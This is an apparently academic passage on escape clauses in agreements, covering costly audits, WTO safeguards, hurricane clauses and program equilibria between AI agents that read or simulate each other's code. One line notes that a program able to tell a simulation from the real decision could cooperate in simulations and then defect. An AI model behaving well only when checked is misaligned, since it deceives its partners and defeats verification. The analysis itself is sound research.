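A manager therefore uses the escape most of the time, in four cases out of five here, although the word suggests something rare. Escapes become rarer as audits cost more, but in this example the change is abrupt. Among rules of this shape, headquarters audits all needs above 0.4 when an audit costs just under 0.02, and none when it costs just over 0.02. This happens because each extra group that headquarters audits at the top lets it lower the cap and remove an equally large group of managers who spend freely, each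 of whom costs it 0.02.

In this example, Halac and Yared's theorem guarantees that the capped rule is best only for audit costs below about 0.0013, but a direct comparison shows that it is still best at 0.005. The alternative is to exempt some managers with higher needs from audits while still auditing those just below them. At an audit cost of 0.005, the loss from overspending by the exempt managers is at least as large as the savings on audits. Headquarters would also have to give extra money to the audited managers just below, to keep them from posing as exempt.

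### When audits are more expensive

When audits cost more, exempting the largest requests from them can be better. Suppose the manager wants only 0.15 more than needed and an audit costs 0.012. The best cap without audits is 0.85, for an expected loss of 0.0090. Adding an audited escape at the top doesn't help, because letting the manager spend the extra 0.15 loses headquarters only ½ × 0.15² = 0.01125, less than the cost of an audit. Headquarters does better with a rule that lets the manager spend up to 0.2, or between 0.8 and 0.85, without an audit, and requires one for anything between 0.2 and 0.8. It then audits only needs between 0.35 and 0.65, and the loss falls to about 0.0075.

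Headquarters can audit medium-sized requests and approve large ones unaudited because there is a limit to how much the manager wants. A manager with a need of 0.35 wants 0.5. An unaudited 0.8 is as far above that as an unaudited 0.2 is below it, so this manager has no reason to ask for the larger amount. A manager with a smaller need prefers 0.2. The audits of medium-sized requests therefore keep 30% of managers to a low limit, and headquarters doesn't have to pay for audits of large requests.

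The trick fails if a party always wants more. Halac and Yared show that in this extreme case, the capped rule with an audited escape is best whenever auditing is worth its cost. Agent A is closer to this case, since it gains by suspending in every period and would choose the largest unaudited exemption available. An agreement with such a party should direct its audits at the largest claims.

### When headquarters cannot refuse a small claim

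These rules require headquarters to do things it will regret. In the first example, a manager with a need of 0.15 would like an audit, because it would raise spending from 0.1 to 0.15. Headquarters has to refuse the audit or penalize the request, because the audit costs more than it is worth. But once an audit has shown that the division needs 0.15, headquarters and the manager would both prefer to spend 0.15. The rule for medium-sized requests is even harder to keep, because it requires headquarters to overpay some audited managers after learning exactly how little they need.

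Halac and Yared therefore also consider a headquarters that still has to audit on request but reconsiders how much to allow once it has seen the result. The manager knows that after any audit, headquarters will allow exactly what the division needs. They prove that if any auditing is worthwhile, the best rule is then always a cap with an audited escape. Exempting the largest requests from audit no longer works. It relied on an unaudited allowance generous enough to keep audited managers from posing as exempt, and headquarters would now cut that allowance back.

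The rule keeps the same form, but its cutoff moves because managers decide whether to ask, so headquarters no longer chooses which needs are worth an audit. If asking costs managers nothing, nearly all of them ask, and the loss in the first example rises to 0.005. If an audit also costs the manager 0.005, those with a need above about 0.05 ask, the cap falls to about 0.02, and the loss is about 0.0048.

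Halac and Yared note that headquarters might now want asking to cost the manager something, whereas it would want asking to be free if it could bind itself. In the example, a fee of 0.025, five times the cost of an audit, would make a manager with a need of 0.2 indifferent between asking and accepting the cap of 0.1. Managers with smaller needs would not ask, and headquarters' loss would return to 0.0043.

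| Rule in the first example | Unaudited spending | Needs audited | Loss to headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | up to 0.8 | none | 0.0147 |
| Audit everyone | none | all | 0.0050 |
| Cap with audited escape, small claims refused | up to 0.1 | above 0.2 | 0.0043 |
| Small claims not refused, asking costs manager 0.005 | up to 0.02 | above 0.05 | 0.0048 |
| Small claims not refused, asking costs manager 0.025 | up to 0.1 | above 0.2 | 0.0043 |

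This fee is an exit price. Even though the audit is perfect and nobody can make a false claim, the fee keeps out claims that are true but too small to be worth checking. A proof-triggered clause can therefore still need a price if the party reviewing the proof is unwilling to reject a genuine but minor emergency.

The table counts only the loss to headquarters. If the fee is a deadweight loss, such as hours of pointless paperwork, 80% of managers each waste 0.025. That averages 0.02 across all managers, which is more than the audits save. Counting that waste, headquarters would do better to charge nothing and audit everyone. As with the burnt price, the fee is worthwhile only if somebody receives it, or if the parties can find a less wasteful way to hold the reviewer to the cutoff.

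### Tariff caps and safeguard investigations

Trade agreements contain rules with a similar structure. Each WTO member negotiates a maximum tariff for each product, called a binding, and may charge any tariff up to that maximum without giving a reason. To exceed it, the government has to hold an investigation and show that imports have injured a domestic industry or are likely to do so. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) bases a theory of this arrangement on Townsend's idea of costly verification.

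In their model, as in Rosendorff and Milner's, only the government knows how much weight it puts on the profits of import-competing industries. The parties can verify that weight at a cost, and they can't pay each other. A government wants a higher tariff than would be best for both countries together, because foreign exporters bear part of the burden. The bigger the importing country is in the market for a product, the more its tariff pushes down the world price and the larger the share exporters bear. Market power thus corresponds to the manager's urge to overspend.

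The parties can provide flexibility with a loose binding, which lets the government raise its tariff when it likes, or with a tight binding and a verified escape. A loose binding avoids the cost of verification but makes abuse easier. Beshkar and Bond conclude that a loose binding is better where market power is small, and verification where it is large. Similarly, in the spending example, an audited escape from the cap at an audit cost of 0.005 is worth having only if the manager wants to overspend by more than 0.1.

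Agents A and B face this choice too. Suppose B lost only 3.2 from a suspension instead of 5. Each false claim would then produce a joint loss of only 0.2, and if A made false claims in all nine ordinary periods, the loss would average 0.18 a period. A free, unchecked clause would be better than one with an audit on every claim whenever an audit cost more than 1.8. It makes sense not to require proof when a party can do little harm by abusing the clause.

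Beshkar and Bond compare the theory with data on 106 WTO members. In 2007, tariffs were below the binding in 54% of the roughly 416,000 country-product combinations, but these accounted for only 22% of imports by value. Tariffs were at the binding, with no slack, in another 24%, which accounted for 65% of imports. Governments have opened safeguard investigations, the descendants of Article XIX, on about 1,600 of the combinations, or 0.4% of the total, covering 1.3% of imports.

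In a larger sample of 114 countries, average bindings are lower on products where the importing country has more market power, and more of these products have been subject to safeguards. Both patterns fit the theory but are hard to explain with the usual model of trade bargaining, in which governments have no need for flexibility and negotiated tariffs don't depend on market power.

The theory also implies that cheaper verification should lead to lower tariff bindings, because a government that can easily prove an emergency needs less room to raise tariffs without proof. Beshkar and Bond cite a 2008 study by Kucik and Reinhardt, which found that countries with antidumping laws are more likely to join the WTO and have lower bindings. The theory predicts this if having such laws makes investigations cheaper.

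These are correlations, and other explanations fit them too. Countries with a lot of market power tend to be rich, and rich countries can better afford trade lawyers and investigators. A country that has cut its bindings for some other reason has no slack left, so it has to use safeguards to raise a tariff. A country with a strong protectionist lobby might pass an antidumping law and join the WTO for its own reasons. The data support the claim that slack and verified escape are substitutes, but they provide little evidence about how well the verification works.

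One difference between theory and practice is who does the checking. In Halac and Yared's model, headquarters audits the manager, whereas a government that wants a safeguard runs the investigation itself, and exporters can contest the result in a dispute. Because the government checks its own claim first, most of the discipline has to come from the dispute stage. Beshkar and Bond count disputes among the costs of verification and suggest that the WTO may have given smaller and poorer members more leeway partly to spare them that expense.

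In the theory, only parties with valid claims ask for an audit, so every audit confirms the claim. In trade, only 681 of roughly 1,600 safeguard investigations, about 42%, ended in a safeguard. The investigations may be turning away weak claims, which would suggest they are honest. If so, the prospect of an investigation doesn't deter weak claims, perhaps because the industries that ask for protection lose little from a failed attempt. Governments may also have dropped some cases for political reasons unrelated to the evidence.

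### From compensation to proof

If parties can afford to check claims of emergency, they should come to rely on checking and stop charging for exits. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2009) finds that something like this happened in the GATT, where members largely stopped demanding compensation for an escape. Instead, they judged each appeal by how severe the emergency was and whether its cause lay outside the government's control. The severity test keeps out claims too small to justify an exception, and the outside-cause test is aimed at governments that bring on their own emergencies.

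The treaty rules moved in the same direction. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, exporters may not retaliate during a safeguard's first three years if the government acted because imports had risen in absolute terms and otherwise followed the rules. During that time, the government's main burden is justifying the safeguard. The popularity of antidumping duties fits this pattern, since they require an investigation but no compensation.

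Beshkar and Bond report that Pelc also looked at individual products and found a smaller gap between tariffs and bindings in sectors that had used trade remedies, exceptions that include safeguards and antidumping duties. This fits the idea that a government that can prove its case needs less freedom to act without proof.

This evidence can't show that proof works better than a price. A government with no slack in a sector has to use a trade remedy if it wants to protect the industry, so low slack could lead to remedies rather than result from them. Governments may have moved away from compensation because they found it hard to agree on the amount, or because importers had the power to stop paying. The GATT also changed in many other ways over the same decades, and there is no comparable treaty that kept compensation to serve as a control.

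Replacing compensation with an investigation would be a loss in the example of agents A and B, where the payment reaches agent B in full. In trade, as Maggi and Staiger explain, part of the compensation never reached the exporters, so the members' switch to investigations could have been an improvement even if the investigations were slow and costly.

### A clause that opens on a measurement

Verification takes less work when the parties agree in advance on a measurement that anyone can check. Some government debt contracts contain a hurricane clause, which lets the borrower postpone payments after a storm that meets a set threshold. Grenada used its clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, without creditors having to investigate its budget or the government having to argue that it was in distress.

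A hurricane suits such a clause unusually well because the government can't cause one and outsiders can measure it. Halac and Yared suggest that audits may be cheaper in extreme situations, because these are more visible. A severe storm is easy to see, while a slow decline in tax revenue would need a real examination. The clause also defines in advance which emergencies are too small to count, so no creditor has to turn away a sympathetic but minor case.

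The drawback is that the reading measures the storm, not the hardship. Suppose emergencies occur in one period in ten, and suspending gains 5 in an emergency and loses 2 otherwise. Agents A and B open their clause on a free reading that appears in eight out of ten real emergencies and, by coincidence, in one ordinary period in twenty. If agent A suspends whenever the reading allows it, the clause is worth 0.08 × 5 − 0.045 × 2 = 0.31 a period. A perfect audit of every claim would do as well if each audit cost 1.9. The choice between them depends on how closely the reading tracks the emergency and how much an audit would cost.

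The agents can also combine the reading with audits. If the reading opens the clause automatically and agent A can ask for an audit when it doesn't, the audits cover the two emergencies in ten that the reading misses. The agents then pay for an audit in only one period in fifty. At a cost of 1.9 per audit, this adds 0.02 × (5 − 1.9) = 0.062, for a total of about 0.37 a period. Most of the remaining shortfall from the ideal of 0.5 comes from ordinary periods in which the reading opens the clause by mistake, and audits requested by agent A can't correct those.

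## Escape clauses written into programs that read each other

Even with a perfect proof or a free measurement, agent B still loses 5 each time it accepts a suspension, so it might not keep its side of the clause. If both agents are computer programs, their owners can settle this in advance by writing the rule for suspensions into the programs and letting each program read the other's code before it acts.

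In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Every program receives the code of the others as input, and the programs' outputs determine the outcome. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

### Programs that cooperate only with their copies

The idea of programs that read each other dates from the 1980s, but Tennenholtz (2004) named it in *Program Equilibrium*. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

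For agents A and B to play such a game, agent B needs something it can withhold. Suppose it gives agent A access to a database each period, which raises agent A's payoff by 6 and lowers agent B's by 1. The table shows each agent's payoff in an ordinary period, with agent A's first.

| | B keeps access open | B cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| A provides the service | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| A suspends the service | 3, −5 | −3, −4 |

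This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, like the trade game.

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. If they are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When both owners submit this program, both agents comply and get 0. If agent A's owner submits anything else, agent B's program detects the difference and cuts access, so agent A gets −3 at best. Agent B's owner would get −4 at best by switching, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

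Unlike the threat in Rosendorff and Milner's game, this one does not require the agents to be patient. Agent B's program reads agent A's program before either acts, so B retaliates in the same period that A cheats. Even an agreement that lasts a single period can therefore hold.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any game with any number of players. The program lists an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. The punishment holds the deviator to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. If all the programs match, each player takes its agreed action, and if one differs, the others punish its owner. He proved that such programs let the players reach any payoffs their actions can produce, as long as no player gets less than the others could force on it. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

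The theorem also covers bad agreements. Programs that read each other can enforce a good escape clause, but their owners have to choose it. In ordinary periods, agent B can hold agent A's payoff to −3, and agent A can hold agent B's to −4. Two matching programs could therefore let agent A suspend access in three ordinary periods out of four while agent B always keeps access open. Agent B would average −3.75, which is better than −4, so its owner would not switch programs.

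The equilibrium is also brittle. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on program games, noted in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one program is enough to break it. Writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", also breaks it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe two communities that each write a slightly different copy-checker, so their programs defect on each other. Owners can prevent this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but that gets harder when separate teams write complicated programs at different times. An escape clause adds definitions and thresholds, each of which is another chance for a mismatch.

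### Running the other program instead of comparing it

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could search for a logical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. When two such programs meet, a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that both find their proofs, so they don't wait for each other forever. But Cooper and colleagues point out that in practice, proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

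Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another run inside it, and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result.

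When ε is 0.01, the chain of nested runs has a 1% chance of stopping at each level, so it goes about 99 levels deep on average. The program at the bottom cooperates outright, the program above copies it, and so on up to the top, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

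Cooperating outright makes the program slightly exploitable. If agent A suspends in every ordinary period, it finds access open one time in a hundred. But its average payoff is 3 − 0.99 × 6 = −2.94, less than the 0 it gets by complying.

The programs no longer have to match to cooperate. Two such programs with different values of ε still cooperate in equilibrium, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). Oesterheld told Filan that his program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs.

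Agreements with three or more parties are harder. If each program runs both of the others, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.98 at ε = 0.01, and the number of runs keeps growing. Running only one of the others, chosen at random, stops the growth, but Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a program that does this can't tell who is at fault, because the player it sees defecting may only be punishing a third player who defected first. In a three-party agreement with an escape clause, an agent that suspends its service to punish someone could likewise be mistaken for one making a false claim.

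Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes how many levels deep the simulation goes, so each program can run all the others at every earlier level and see who defected first. These programs can reach any payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the punishment would. Without shared random numbers, programs that work by simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can.

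### The clause as a program

By reading or running agent A's program, agent B can find out what agent A does in hardship and what it does in ordinary periods. It can't find out which kind of period this is. That information is in agent A's log, so the program for a proof-triggered clause has to check whether agent A has disclosed it. Agent B's program could look like this:

```
run agent A's program to find out what it will do
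if agent A complies:
    comply
else if agent A has disclosed proof of hardship:
    comply, and tolerate the suspension
else:
    punish
```

For agent B, complying means keeping access open and punishing means cutting it. Agent A's program provides the service in ordinary periods. In hardship, it discloses the log and suspends the service if agent B's program would accept the log. If agent B's program would reject valid proof, agent A's program punishes it by suspending the service. Because the two programs run each other, each also needs a small chance of cooperating without running the other, or they would never finish.

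Agent B's owner has to commit to the program before any log arrives. Once agent B has seen proof of hardship, accepting it gives a payoff of −5 and cutting access gives −4, so an agent free to decide at that point would cut access. Before the period starts, however, the owner prefers a program that accepts valid proof. The clause lowers agent B's payoff by 0.5 a period on average, whereas a program that rejects valid proof leads agent A to suspend in every period, which lowers agent B's payoff by at least 4.

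Programs that read each other supply the fourth premise of the argument for dropping the price, which is that both parties keep to a clause that depends on proof. This assumes that each agent runs the program it displays and that nobody replaces that program partway through the period.

### What proof adds to commitment

Programs that read each other might seem to make proof unnecessary, since each could simply check that the other contains an honest escape clause. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, shows why this fails. In Forges' game, the players make conditional commitments after each has learned its own situation but not the others', and nobody can prove anything. Forges found that they can reach exactly those payoffs that meet three conditions:

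- The players' actions can produce the payoffs.
- The payoffs are interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the stage at which a player knows only its own situation, and the condition is that the player, whatever its situation, does at least as well as it would if the others punished it.
- The payoffs are incentive compatible.

A free escape clause fails the last condition. In an ordinary period, agent A gets 0 by being honest and 3 by claiming hardship. Reading agent A's code doesn't help agent B, because agent A's owner, who knows that the period is ordinary, can submit the same program that it would submit in hardship.

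Making agent A burn 3 for each suspension meets the condition, as does compensation or a price charged in the agents' own services. Suppose agent B's program lets agent A suspend whenever it claims hardship, but uses a shared random number to cut off A's access in half of those periods. Agent A then loses 3 on average for each claim, which cancels its gain from a false one. Agent B saves half of the 1 it loses by providing access, so this wastes slightly less than burning 3.

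| Clause | A's gain from a false claim | Joint value per period | Works without proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free suspension in hardship | 3 | 0.5 | No |
| A burns 3 per suspension | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| A loses access in half of its suspensions | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| A pays B 5 per suspension | −2 | 0.5 | Yes |

The price can't go above 6, because agent A could suspend without paying in hardship and accept the loss of access. This limit works like *K* in the trade game, the price above which a country leaves the treaty.

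*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Forges' game by letting players prove their situations. They can also show the proof only to others whose commitments meet a requirement. Incentive compatibility is then no longer required. The players can reach any interim individually rational payoffs that their actions can produce, so the free escape clause becomes available.

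The condition is no longer needed because the other players now act on what a player has proved about itself. In an ordinary period, agent A would still like agent B to treat it as being in hardship, but A has no log that would make B do so.

For some problems, no price can replace the proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, trade cannot be both fully efficient and incentive compatible. Commitments without proof must then leave some gains from trade unrealized, whatever terms the parties set.

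An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gives an example where sorting by price wastes a lot. Two firms bid for a prize, and both must pay their bids. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, both keep their values secret and each bids half the square of its value. On average, the prize is worth 2/3 to the winner, and the firms spend a total of 1/3 on bids, half of that value. If they could prove their values and commit to act on the proof, the firm with the higher value could win with a token bid while the other bid nothing. Without proof, this would fail because a firm with a low value would claim a high one.

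### The device behind the theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove their theorem by constructing a commitment device with two rules. Under the disclosure rule, a player proves its situation to each player who has submitted the agreed device and to nobody else. Under the action rule, a player carries out its part of the agreement if everyone has submitted the agreed device, and otherwise punishes.

Both rules depend on which devices the others have submitted, not on what the others will disclose or do. This avoids a deadlock in which each player waits for the others to disclose first. Tennenholtz's copy-checker avoids endless simulation in the same way.

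For each player, the others need one punishment that deters it in every situation, because a deviator has no reason to reveal which situation it is in. Agent B can deter agent A by cutting its access, which leaves agent A with at most 3 − 6 = −3 in an ordinary period, compared with 0 under the clause, and at most 10 − 6 = 4 in hardship, compared with 10. If access were worth less than 3 to agent A, the threat would fail in ordinary periods, and proof of hardship would no longer protect the agreement.

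With more than two players, the punishers keep proving their situations to one another so they can coordinate. They reveal nothing to the deviator, because some punishments work only while the deviator is uncertain about the punishers' situations.

Agents A and B need less than the theorem provides. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that each player can prove exactly what its situation is, but here agent A only needs to be able to prove hardship, because agent B's program treats any period without proof as ordinary. Agent A also doesn't need to choose who sees its log, because the log contains nothing harmful to reveal. Conditions on disclosure matter when proof is dangerous to give, as in the paper's example of a country that can't prove its military strength without exposing a weak point.

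### The program version and its margin of error

The theorem's device cooperates only with itself, so it is as brittle as the copy-checker. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also write a program that extends Oesterheld's idea to private information. Other programs can run it to get an action or a decision about disclosure.

When choosing how to act, the program checks whether the others disclose, and punishes if any of them doesn't. If all disclose, then with probability ε it plays its agreed part without further checks, and otherwise it runs the others and plays its part only if they play theirs. When deciding whether to disclose, it discloses unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise discloses if the others disclose and play their parts. It also discloses to players who are correctly punishing someone else, so that they can act together.

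All the programs take these small chances from shared random numbers, so copies at the same level of the simulation either all cooperate outright or all don't. The programs can't see which level they are on. A program that could tell a simulation from the real decision could behave well in simulations and then defect.

These programs form an approximate equilibrium. With a probability of (1 − ε)², neither of the first two levels cooperates outright, and the others punish a deviator as they should. In the remaining cases it may get away with deviating. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no player can gain more by switching programs than

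u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1),

where u is the highest payoff that any player can get in the game. At ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02u.

The bound covers the worst case, where punishment is only just strong enough. Punishment in the example is much stronger. Agent A gains at most 3 − 6 × (1 − ε)² by switching programs in an ordinary period, which is −2.88 at ε = 0.01 and still negative at ε = 0.25. With a punishment this strong, the free clause is an exact equilibrium for agent A, even with leaks.

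A larger ε also makes the program more practical to run. The simulation is sure to end only when an event with probability ε occurs at two levels in a row, which takes about 10,100 levels on average at ε = 0.01 but only 20 at ε = 0.25. The number of calls multiplies from one level to the next, so a direct run at ε = 0.01 would be impractical unless the programs reused earlier results. A harsher punishment lets the owners choose a larger ε and get an answer sooner.

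A larger ε also has drawbacks for an honest player. The player's program may disclose its situation outright to a partner that then breaks the agreement. It also sometimes cuts off a partner's disclosure program before it answers, to make sure that the simulation ends, and then punishes a partner that would have cooperated.

### How a program marks a suspension as legitimate

The price also served to show that a party that suspends means to return. Today's log is weak evidence of that, but agent A's code is better. Agent B can run agent A's program on an invented record of an ordinary period and see that the service resumes. Agent B can then tell from the log that the clause applies now, and from the code that the suspension will end when the hardship does. An agent that meant to quit for good would need a different program, and agent B would see the difference.

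When programs can read each other's escape clauses, a payment is unnecessary as a mark, but only while those programs stay in place. If agent A's owner can install a new program overnight, the current code is no more binding than a promise. A payment still works as a mark in that case, so owners who can't commit to a program may want a price on escape clauses even if every emergency is easy to prove.

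The mark also has to reach everyone who might retaliate. Suppose a third agent, C, relies on agent A's service and sees only that it has stopped. If agent A has shown its log only to agent B, agent C's program will treat the suspension as a breach and punish agent A. Everyone would see a payment on a public ledger at once. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's construction, each player discloses to every other player that follows the agreement. This also solves the problem, but it means showing the log to more parties.

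### Programs that accept different evidence

The programs described so far agree on what proves a hardship. Suppose agent A's program discloses its server log as proof, while agent B's program accepts only a statement signed by the hosting company. Both owners want the same clause, and neither means to cheat. When agent A's program runs agent B's, it finds that agent B would reject a valid log, so it punishes agent B. Agent B's program detects a suspension without acceptable proof and punishes agent A.

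The clause then lowers the agents' combined payoff to an average of −6.3 a period, compared with 0 under an agreement with no escape clause. In nine periods out of ten there is no hardship, and mutual punishment reduces their combined payoff by 7. In the tenth, agent A's gain from suspending happens to offset the other losses.

Programs that run each other also have this problem. They respond only to behavior, so differences in wording don't affect them, but different standards of proof lead to different behavior. Running agent A's program more often would only confirm that it suspends in cases that agent B's owner considers unproved. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory leaves it unclear how severely to punish a partner that defects slightly more than agreed, and an agent with a slightly looser standard of proof is such a partner.

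DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that if developers don't coordinate, one agent may be unable to confirm that another's commitment meets its conditions for disclosure. They doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers plan for it. The same would apply to the language models that Cooper and colleagues imagine as players, whose prompts serve as their programs.

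The damage is smaller if each program refuses only the claims it can't verify and keeps complying in ordinary periods, rather than treating an unfamiliar standard as a breach. In hardship, Agent A would then have to either comply or suspend and lose access for that period. Either choice brings the joint result to 0 in this example, so the agents lose only the 0.5 that the clause was worth.

### Agreeing on a price instead

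The agents could also fall back on a price, so that agent A may suspend by burning 3 if agent B's program doesn't recognize its evidence. The clause is then worth 0.2 a period even if agent B never accepts evidence, and 0.35 if it accepts evidence in half of the real emergencies. Each program only has to check that the payment took place, without interpreting the other's records. Agents without a common currency could use a loss of access instead of a payment, as in the clause that cuts agent A off in half of its suspensions.

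A price may be easier to agree on than a standard of proof because it is a single number. If agent A pays agent B for each suspension, any amount between 3 and 6 deters false claims without driving agent A out of the agreement. Owners who prefer different amounts within that range can split the difference without reducing their combined payoff. A standard of proof has many more parts, such as which sensor counts, who signs the record and how old it may be, and there is no midpoint between options like a server log and a signed statement.

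But the right price depends on facts that the parties may hide. Agent A's owner has a reason to understate how tempting a false claim is, because that lowers the price. If the temptation is really 4.5 and the agents settle on burning 3, agent A will suspend in every period and the clause will lose 2.95 a period. Setting the price too high does much less harm. With a temptation of 3, burning 4 instead of 3 loses only an extra 0.1 a period, so owners who are unsure should err on the high side.

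The GATT's history also gives some reason for doubt, because its members largely gave up bargaining over compensation and judged each other's emergencies instead. This suggests that they found a standard easier to apply than a price. But they had decades of shared practice and a common treaty text. Agents from developers who have never coordinated would have to build a standard first, and a price would give them a working escape clause until they did.

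## When proving an emergency gives away too much

Even when two agents agree on what counts as proof, one may prefer to pay to use the escape clause, because a record that proves an emergency usually reveals other information too. Agent A's server log might show the outage along with who A's customers are and how little spare capacity A has.

### The country with a weak point

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and each side suffers losses from the fighting. Country 2 knows whether its own army is strong or weak, but country 1 does not.

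Suppose that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 then expects 0.6 from war if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and it would accept no smaller share. If country 1 thinks there is a one-in-four chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2. A weak country 2 accepts, which leaves country 1 with 0.8. A strong one refuses and fights, which leaves country 1 with an expected 0.2. Country 1 therefore averages 0.65, more than the 0.4 it would keep by offering 0.6 and always avoiding war. When country 2 is strong, the war destroys 0.2 that the two could have shared.

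Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that information, country 1 would not attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. With it, country 1 would gain by attacking, whatever the two had agreed about the territory. If country 2 loses another 0.2 in the attack, it gets 0.4 by admitting inspectors and 0.6 by going to war instead. It therefore goes to war even though it could have proved its strength.

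Unravelling, in which parties disclose because silence looks like having nothing to show, doesn't help here. A strong country 2 would also stay silent, so country 1 can't conclude that a silent one is weak. War then works like a payment that no one receives. A weak country 2 gains nothing by fighting instead of accepting 0.2, so a strong one can show its strength by fighting, without revealing the weak point.

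DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to have similar problems. An agent that can only prove something by sharing its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated parts, may expose information that others can exploit.

### Losing the gains to revised terms

Suppose the inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect a strong country 2 to let them in, but with the payoffs in their example, country 2 would gain nothing by doing so. Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6, exactly what country 2 expects from war, and would keep all of the 0.2 that peace saves.

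Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study this problem in general. If a buyer proves exactly how much she values a product, the seller charges her that much and she is no better off than if she hadn't bought it. An insurance customer who discloses everything gets a contract that is barely worth accepting. Some bargaining power doesn't make full disclosure worthwhile. If the buyer names the price half of the time, her disclosure matters only in the other half, when the seller uses it against her.

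Unravelling can therefore fail even when proof is free and everyone knows it exists. Ali and colleagues find equilibria with full disclosure, partial disclosure and none. Partial disclosure can help both sides. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a seller without evidence charges 0.5. A buyer who proves only that her value is at most 0.5 gets a price of 0.25. Buyers with values between 0.25 and 0.5 now buy the product, and nobody pays more than before.

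Agent A's log proves that a suspension is worth 10 to it. If agent B could set a fee after reading the log, it could ask for almost 6, because agent A's alternative is to suspend without permission and lose access worth 6. Agent A would keep little more than 4. A proof-triggered clause prevents this by setting the fee at zero before agent A discloses anything, but this protection ends with the agreement. When the agents negotiate a renewal, agent B knows more about agent A's emergencies and can demand more for the same clause.

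### Prove or pay

The agreement can let agent A either prove its hardship and suspend for free, or pay 3 and suspend without explanation. Suppose agent A loses nothing by showing the log in half of its emergencies and loses 4 in the other half.

In an emergency, agent A shows its log if the log is harmless and keeps the full gain of 10. If the log is sensitive, showing it would leave agent A with 6, so it pays 3 instead and keeps 7. In ordinary periods it complies, as before. The table compares the menu with clauses that offer only one of the options. The last column counts the harm from disclosure as a loss that benefits nobody.

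| Clause | A's gain, harmless log | A's gain, sensitive log | Joint value per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 3, proof not accepted | 7 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Proof only | 10 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Prove, or pay 3 | 10 | 7 | 0.35 |

The price still has to be at least 3, or agent A would use the silent exit in ordinary periods. But it can now be at most 4 instead of 10, because agent A would rather show a sensitive log than pay more than 4. If the temptation in ordinary periods were 4.5, no price could both deter false claims and attract agent A in a sensitive emergency. The option to pay would go unused, and the clause would be worth 0.3. So besides deterring false claims, the price in this menu lets agent A keep its log private, and it only works if privacy is worth more to agent A than a false claim.

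If proof were the only way out, agent A would reveal any log that cost it less than 10 to disclose. This agrees with *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theory of why firms withhold information. In that theory, disclosure costs prevent unravelling only if they exceed the benefit of disclosure for some firms.

Whether the menu's 0.35 in the table improves on requiring proof depends on who gains from the disclosure. If the log weakens agent A's position at the next renewal, agent B gains roughly what agent A loses. Requiring proof then only transfers 4 between the agents, so the clause reaches the full 0.5. The menu is worth only 0.35 because agent A burns 3 to avoid losing 4 to agent B. Adding a silent exit raises the total only when disclosure destroys more than the price does, as when a competitor or a thief misuses the log. If agent A can pay agent B instead of burning the money, any price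 between 3 and 4 brings the menu to 0.5, whether disclosure transfers value or destroys it.

### What a payment reveals

Under the menu, only an agent with a sensitive log pays. When agent A pays, agent B can infer that the emergency is real and that agent A's log is sensitive. When paying was the only way out, agent B could infer only that the emergency was real.

This may do no harm. Country 1 already knows that country 2 has a weak point, and it doesn't learn where from a refusal to admit inspectors. For a company, though, news of a sudden switch from showing logs to paying could be damaging. If the suspicion alone harms agent A by more than 1, paying leaves it more than 4 worse off in total, and it does better to show the log.

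An agent that pays to hide a log has some cover if agents also pay for other reasons. Suppose one log in four is lost in the emergency, regardless of what it contained. Out of eight emergencies, agent A shows a harmless log in three, pays to hide a sensitive one in three, and pays in the other two because its log was lost, so only three of its five payments hide something.

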